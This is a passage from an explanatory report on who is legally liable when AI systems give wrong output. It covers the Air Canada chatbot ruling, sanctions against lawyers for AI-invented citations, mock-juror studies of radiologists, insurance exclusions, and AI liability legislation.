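The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss through advice that Moffatt reasonably relied on. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the website. The link did not excuse Air Canada either, because customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges, plus interest and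 fees.

The decision is famous partly because the sum was so small and the defence so odd, but the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company that could show it had asked its chatbot thousands of questions about refunds and corrected the wrong answers would at least have a serious argument that it took reasonable care.

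That argument might not help if the customer invokes apparent authority instead, a rule that *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses. Under this rule, a company can be bound by an agent who reasonably seems to have permission to speak for it. A chatbot with the company's logo and an official customer service role fits this description well. The customer would not need to prove carelessness, but would need to have relied on the chatbot reasonably. Someone who tricks a chatbot into selling a car for a dollar should therefore not expect to get the car.

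In May 2026, a German appeal court went further than the Canadian tribunal, in a ruling that is not yet final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) describes a medical practice whose website chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop, and held that it would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. Because the association sought an order rather than damages, no patient had to show a loss. The ruling resembles the Munich decision against Google, except that the company held responsible here was a deployer.

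### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts are much less forgiving when the person relying on AI is a professional who could have checked its output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith based on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

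A judge imposes a sanction like this to protect the court, not to compensate for negligence, so it doesn't matter whether the client lost anything. A client who did lose something could bring a separate malpractice claim, which is a realistic prospect after severe sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed case-terminating sanctions over a lawyer's false citations, and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

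The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US cases, and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose quickly:

| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
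| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to mid-October | 361 |

Not all of these cases ended in punishment. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, usually where the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. In the 158 with a significant payment, the median was $3,000. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Part of the increase in cases may come from judges and opponents now knowing what to look for. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's separate list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

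The largest payment in Vaquill's count was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. It followed what the judge called a coverup, in which the lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and also said that an early admission might have reduced the penalty.

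Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty to check its output. In one of the 2026 cases, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research product from Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which research tools made for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The errors aren't limited to citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing with police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

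Training and a written policy can protect a firm even when they don't prevent a mistake. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and didn't check the citations. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court did not penalize the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

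The Hand formula helps explain why judges have so little patience with lawyers who don't check their citations. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and gives a definite answer, so the burden of checking is tiny compared with the possible harm. A doctor can't look up in a database whether a patient's lung has collapsed, so the lawyers' cases are a poor guide to how strictly courts will treat a doctor who followed a wrong result after a proper examination.

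### Malpractice claims and mock jurors

There is much less case law about clinicians. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha found so few decisions about AI that they also drew on cases about older software. There seems to be no count of malpractice claims comparable to Charlotin's database. Many claims settle privately, and a patient may never learn that the doctor used AI. A lack of published judgments is therefore weak evidence that AI has caused little harm. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a doctor's liability for relying on wrong AI advice as highly contentious.

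Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave about 1,300 US adults a short description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied only what participants read about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no.

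| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were about as harsh as when there was no AI, unless they also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no problem. Learning the error rates made participants more lenient in every comparison, although the effect was smaller for lung cancer. A provider that documents its error rates may therefore also help its customers' doctors in court.

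It is less clear whether the participants used those rates sensibly. If half of an AI's alarms are false, an alarm still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. Perhaps participants who saw no figure assumed that the alarm was almost certainly right, and the figure corrected that assumption among those who saw it. Real jurors would also hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, so these percentages are not the radiologist's chances of losing a trial.

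In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient suffered harm after a drug treatment. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of the standard dose gave no similar protection. So lay people may be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than Price, Gerke and Cohen feared.

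### Does fear of being sued make operators defer?

Neither experiment observed doctors at work, so the evidence on this point is indirect. If doctors believe jurors think like those in the radiology study, they have a reason to act on alarms, because an alarm in the records makes a missed diagnosis look worse. They have much less reason to accept an all-clear, since the AI's agreement alone gave the radiologist little protection.

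Fear of liability probably pushes doctors towards whichever choice looks more cautious, which sometimes means rejecting the software's result. At the hospital, the software raises 121 alarms on 1,000 bedside images, and 45 are false. A nervous doctor might check all 121 with ultrasound, which is cheap and arguably good practice. But in cancer screening, following up every alarm could lead to many unnecessary biopsies. A doctor who accepts the green box at four in the morning is more likely to be tired or rushed than worried about a lawsuit.

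Requiring doctors to justify only their overrides of an AI system adds to the pressure to follow it, because only an override then leaves a written reason that a patient's lawyer can attack. Recording a short reason whether they follow or override the system would be fairer to doctors, though it would take more of their time.

### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the operator for failures that the operator had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, but the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Automation leaves operators with less control over a system and less practice at running it, yet they are still the most visible people when it fails. Elish and Tim Hwang call someone who absorbs legal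 responsibility in this way a "liability sponge".

A common example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified Herzberg. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

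Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* treats the driver's distraction as an example of how attention fades when people passively monitor a reliable system. That is a fair criticism of the job Uber designed. But the driver, Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, and although her lawyers disputed that she was watching it, she could have chosen not to stream it. The case is better evidence that Uber escaped too lightly than that the driver did nothing wrong.

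Htin goes further and argues that the law may require oversight nobody can provide. Suppose a hospital buys AI because it detects tumours from patterns too subtle for human eyes. A doctor can't verify such a result by looking at the image, however long they look, so the burden in the Hand formula becomes practically infinite. Htin argues that a regulator who requires oversight here is in effect requiring people to breach their duty.

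Negligence law doesn't require the impossible, so a doctor who could not have detected an error should not be liable for missing it. But the standard ignores individual weaknesses, so a junior doctor can still be liable for an error that he or she could never have caught. If no doctor could have caught it, the patient has to sue someone else, most obviously the hospital that described the doctor's brief review as a safeguard. Giorgetti and colleagues give the example of a clinic that has doctors review AI output and then gives them more patients, because reviewing is supposed to be quick. The doctors end up accepting nearly everything, and they may take part of the blame for a workload the clinic chose. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in such a role without designing the work around human abilities or training staff to handle failures. The duties in Articles 14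 and 26 of the EU's AI Act could support a similar argument once they apply.

The main argument for keeping operators liable is that they often have the last chance to prevent harm. The provider can't see the patient, and the hospital's managers are not there at four in the morning. If doctors knew they would never be responsible for accepting a wrong result, some would probably check less. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, offers some experimental support for this. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid, and those who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of over-reliance than those who did not. However, the students faced only an interview after the experiment, which is much milder than a lawsuit years later, and they had enough control over the task to do better.

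Courts can also divide liability between the operator and others. The jury in *Benavides* split the blame between the distracted driver and Tesla, and a court could do the same in the hospital case. If the doctor had two minutes for the image, a clear warning and a radiologist to call, the doctor should bear most of the blame for not reading it. If the hospital allowed 20 seconds per image and had nobody on call, the hospital should pay most of the compensation, although the doctor could still have refused to send the patient home on the basis of a green box alone.

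## Finding and closing liability gaps in advance

Even when a court divides the blame fairly, an injured patient may not receive compensation. A liability gap is harm that no one must compensate, or whose cost falls on someone who could not have prevented it. A hospital can find many of these gaps before it buys X-ray software by working out who would pay if a particular patient were harmed.

### How the gaps arise

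A patient can be harmed even when nobody was careless. For example, the company may have tested its software properly, the hospital may have followed the instructions, and a competent doctor may have examined the patient and the image, but the software and the doctor both missed a small lung collapse. A negligence claim against the company, the hospital or the doctor would fail. A product liability claim might fail too, because software that misses 4% of collapses on images of standing patients isn't necessarily defective. This gap is much older than AI, since patients have always gone uncompensated for some mistakes that competent doctors make.

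In other cases somebody was careless, but the patient can't prove who. Suppose a judge is certain that one party's carelessness caused the harm, and thinks there is a 40% chance it was the company's, 40% the hospital's and 20% the radiologist's. The patient usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. None of the three claims reaches 50%, so the patient may get nothing, although some legal systems relax the rule in such cases. This can easily happen if nobody recorded which version of the software was running or what it displayed.

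A party that is clearly liable may be unable to pay. A start-up can go bankrupt, and a foreign company may have no assets anywhere the patient can realistically sue.

The law also doesn't cover some kinds of loss. If a bad update forces the hospital to reread 5,000 images at two minutes each, its radiologists lose about 167 hours. Negligence law in many countries rarely compensates purely financial losses like this, the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate businesses, and the hospital's contract may exclude them.

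Contracts can create a liability gap by moving the cost to the party with less bargaining power. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, quotes a commentator on AI in radiology who says software companies "do not typically have much exposure", which leaves hospital practitioners to bear the cost.

### A missed collapse that costs $1,000,000

Suppose the software wrongly clears a portable X-ray, a radiologist accepts the result, and the patient's loss comes to $1,000,000. A court assigns 40% of the fault to the provider for letting the software clear portable X-rays, 40% to the hospital for not showing staff the limit, 20% to the radiologist for a hurried reading, and none to the patient.

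| Rule and circumstances | Patient receives | Provider bears | Hospital bears | Radiologist bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share, and all can pay | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Each pays only its share, but the provider is out of reach | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| The hospital must pay everything, and the provider is out of reach | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
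| The hospital must pay everything, and its contract caps recovery from the provider at $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |

The first two rows assume several liability, under which each party owes only its own share. If the patient cannot collect from the provider, $400,000 goes unpaid. The other two rows assume joint and several liability, under which the patient can collect the full amount from any liable party, who then seeks contributions from the rest. Patients will often choose the hospital because it is nearby and insured. This protects the patient but leaves the hospital to cover what the provider does not pay. With the cap, the hospital and radiologist together pay $900,000, although their combined share of the fault is $600,000.

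Countries and US states differ on which rule applies, and some use one rule for medical bills and another for pain and suffering. Some also divide a missing party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In that case, if the provider disappeared, the hospital would pay about $667,000 and the radiologist about $333,000.

The last row also assumes that the cap is enforceable and that it covers the hospital's claims for contribution as well as for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap, for instance after gross negligence. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it and could collect $400,000 from the provider directly. The hospital would still lose money if it had promised to reimburse the provider for patients' claims. If the radiologist is an employee, the hospital or its insurer will often pay that $200,000 too.

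### Indemnities and caps

The hospital can ask the provider to indemnify it for claims caused by the software and to raise the cap. Software contracts often cap liability at about a year's fees, so a hospital that pays $100,000 a year could easily end up with the $100,000 cap in the example. Raising it to $400,000 would cost the provider another $300,000 on each claim like this one. If such a claim arises once every 30 years at each hospital, the extra cost averages $10,000 a year per hospital, which the hospital could offer to cover by paying 10% more. The provider may still refuse, because one faulty update could bring claims from hundreds of hospitals in the same year.

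Providers usually limit an indemnity to uses that follow the instructions. If the instructions exclude bedside images, the hospital has no protection for the use that worries it most. Stating the software's limits honestly can therefore narrow the indemnity, and a hospital that intends to use the software at the bedside needs to negotiate explicit coverage for that use.

An indemnity is also worth no more than the provider's ability to pay. According to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, technology errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty technology services, typically exclude liability that a company takes on through an AI indemnity clause. Armilla sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this claim, but insurers commonly exclude liability that a policyholder assumes by contract. A start-up could therefore sign a $5 million indemnity with no insurance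 to cover it.

### Notice of changes, and logs

The provider's duty to notify the hospital should cover changes to the X-ray software, changes to any model it is built on, and any limits the provider discovers in the software. Notice is most useful if it arrives before the update, with new results for each condition, and if the hospital may keep the old version while it tests the new one. Providers have good reasons to resist letting hospitals keep old versions, since supporting them is expensive and some updates fix security holes. Providers also can't report a change that their own supplier never mentioned.

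A warning from the provider can also increase the hospital's liability. If the provider reports that bedside misses have risen and nobody at the hospital acts, a court might assign 60% of the fault to the hospital and only 20% to the provider. The hospital should name someone to read these notices before it asks the provider to send them.

Logs help establish fault that is otherwise hard to prove. A log should preserve the exact message and warnings on the screen, as well as the details the hospital already records to monitor everyday use. If the log shows that a software fault kept the bedside warning from appearing, much of the radiologist's 20% should move to the provider. But a log can't show whether the doctor read a warning that did appear, and it may expose the hospital's own failings, such as 20-second readings all night.

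The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but patients often have years to sue. If the provider stores the logs, the hospital needs a right to copies that still applies if the contract ends or the provider goes bankrupt.

### Insurance and the end of "silent AI"

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under ordinary cover. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending it. Insurers worry that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, as when many hospitals install the same faulty update. They also have few past losses on which to base premiums.

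In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition, which covers trained systems "with the ability to create content or responses". The company's report-drafting tool clearly fits this definition. The X-ray software only classifies images, a task the article distinguishes from generative AI, but an insurer could argue that "no collapsed lung, 97% confidence" is a response.

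Lawyers for policyholders have described two conflicting principles for how courts read exclusions. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that courts read "arising out of" broadly, so an exclusion could defeat a claim only loosely connected with AI. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* emphasises that courts must read exclusions narrowly and will not enforce broad wording that defeats the purpose of a policy. As of July 2026, there was still no leading court decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody knew how many had adopted them.

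Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might refuse to cover a risk at all. A hospital is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy. But broad exclusions may leave customers unsure what they have bought. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, expects "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

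For a missed diagnosis, the hospital's malpractice policy matters more than its general liability policy, which usually excludes professional services. In October 2025 an executive of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion, though some other insurers were adding special terms. The hospital should ask its own insurer about AI exclusions and special terms at every renewal.

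The provider may be in a worse position. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies, among others, that applies to any use or development of AI. A provider whose policy includes it could have no errors and omissions cover for its main product.

Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers up to $25 million per customer but only $5 million per model, so five losses like the one in the example would use up the limit for the X-ray software. The product page lists financial loss and property damage but not bodily injury. Armilla (2026) announced in January that the policy now included traditional general liability cover, which normally includes bodily injury, so a buyer would have to check the policy wording.

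Another company, Testudo, explicitly covers bodily injury and offers up to $8.5 million in coverage, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. Its policy is for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, and Testudo did not initially plan to insure developers. The policy might therefore suit a hospital that uses the report-drafting tool, but not the company that makes it.

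### The withdrawn EU directive and California's AB 316

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive might not have helped the patient in the hospital example, because its recitals excluded harm caused by a human decision that merely took AI advice into account.

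The proposal never had secure support. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* notes that the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025. By then the Commission had announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the announcement followed US criticism of EU rules on AI, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal withdrawal notice appeared on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A patient who blames a careless deployer must therefore still rely on national law.

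California took a much smaller step with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The X-ray company can't escape liability by saying its neural network made the decision by itself. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, that the software did not cause the harm, or that the hospital was more to blame.

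Trade unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban removes an excuse, but the patient still has to prove a claim and find a defendant who can pay. It would not change any figure in the $1,000,000 example.

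### US federal proposals

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would change several of those figures. If the provider is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could be liable to the same extent as the provider and could then seek reimbursement from it. The patient would recover the missing $400,000, but the hospital would get little back from a bankrupt provider. To make foreign providers easier to sue, the bill would require them to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers before offering a product in the country.

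The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limit liability. A $100,000 cap on $400,000 of fault seems likely to qualify, but the bill doesn't define "unreasonably". Its rule on shared fault is unclear too. The bill would make each party jointly and severally liable, but only for the harm its own conduct caused, which seems to mix the two rules in the table.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or by intentionally misusing it "contrary to its intended use". An emergency department that knowingly used queue-sorting software to send patients home might fit that description. A junior doctor who had never heard of the bedside limit probably would not, and state law would still govern the hospital's ordinary carelessness in training that doctor.

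Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which could raise fairness objections. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. The bill is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January, when it would lapse.

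A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them but would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Either could displace AB 316, depending on the final wording. By contrast, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

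Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and plan legislation that may clarify when AI companies are liable. However, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) names no specific bill, so a hospital signing a contract now should assume that federal law will not protect it.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a more direct approach to self-driving cars. The government can authorise a car to drive itself in specified places and conditions. While the car is driving itself, the company behind the system is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. That person must still take over when the car signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The documented operating domain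 therefore helps determine who is responsible at any moment. Autopilot, as it worked in the Florida crash, would not have qualified for authorisation because it needed constant supervision.

The immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation is covered by a 2018 Act, which requires the car's insurer to pay people injured while the car was driving itself and lets the insurer then claim against whoever was liable. Under a similar rule for hospitals, an insurer would pay the patient the full $1,000,000 and then resolve the dispute over page 41 with the provider.

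A clear line would be harder to draw in a hospital, where the doctor and the software usually work on the same image. It can be hard to draw in a car too, because someone who has stopped watching the road may take over badly. The British system is also largely untested. The government planned to have the whole 2024 Act working in the second half of 2027.

### For and against strict liability

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for businesses that run high-risk AI systems. Supporters of strict liability want injured people to be compensated without having to prove that someone was careless with software they can't inspect. The provider, which has the test results, can spread the cost across its customers. Strict liability also gives the provider a reason to look for unknown limits, since it will pay for the harm whether or not a court thinks it should have found them.

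Opponents worry that such liability will drive out useful systems. In the earlier example of 1,000 bedside images a year, the software helped doctors find about 12 more collapses but led them to miss about six others. Suppose the provider had to pay €50,000 for each of those six, or €300,000 a year. The provider would earn nothing from the 12 successes, worth €600,000 to patients, unless the hospital paid a higher price. If the hospital refused and the provider blocked bedside use, a net six more patients a year would go undiagnosed.

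However, the provider could avoid most of that compensation if it stopped displaying "no collapsed lung" on bedside images. A strictly liable provider would have a financial reason to look for this design. In a negligence claim, the patient's lawyer would have to think of it and show that a reasonable company would have used it.

Strict liability can protect patients less than its name suggests. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable despite taking "all possible care", but the patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Lawmakers also disagree about whether to allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Germany and Sweden plan to retain it to keep insurance prices predictable and preserve incentives to innovate, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. If strict liability bankrupts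 a small provider, its patients return to the situation in the second row of the table.

Strict liability is easiest to justify when the provider controls where the system works and nobody checks its output. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose language model, whose provider can't see most of its uses. In New Zealand, a public scheme compensates patients for medical injuries without proof of fault, and in return they give up most rights to sue. This helps a patient much more than suing a bankrupt start-up would, but it gives the company little financial reason to improve its software.

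### Before signing the contract

The hospital should get written answers to these questions while it can still buy from someone else:

- Which version did the provider test, on which kinds of image, and what did it leave untested? The results should be part of the contract, so that the provider is promising something specific.
- Does the stated intended use cover what staff will really do, including portable X-rays at night? If not, can the software block those images?
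- How much of a $1,000,000 claim would the hospital bear after every cap and exclusion? It should repeat the calculation with the provider bankrupt.
- Has the hospital promised to reimburse the provider for patients' claims? If so, it should limit that promise to harm caused by its own fault.
- What insurance does the provider have? The hospital should read the policy for AI exclusions, bodily injury, liability assumed by contract, and limits shared with other customers.
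- Has the hospital's malpractice insurer confirmed in writing that it covers diagnoses made with this software, for the radiologists as well as the hospital?
- How early will the provider announce changes, including changes to a model it buys from someone else? May the hospital test an update first and refuse it?
- Who keeps the logs, do they show what was on the screen, and will they last as long as a patient has to sue?
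- In which country would the hospital have to sue the provider, and does the provider have assets there?
- Will the hospital modify the software or put its own name on it? Under the new EU product rules, either step can make a deployer liable as a manufacturer, as Chambers explains.
- Can the hospital stop using the software at the bedside without paying a penalty?
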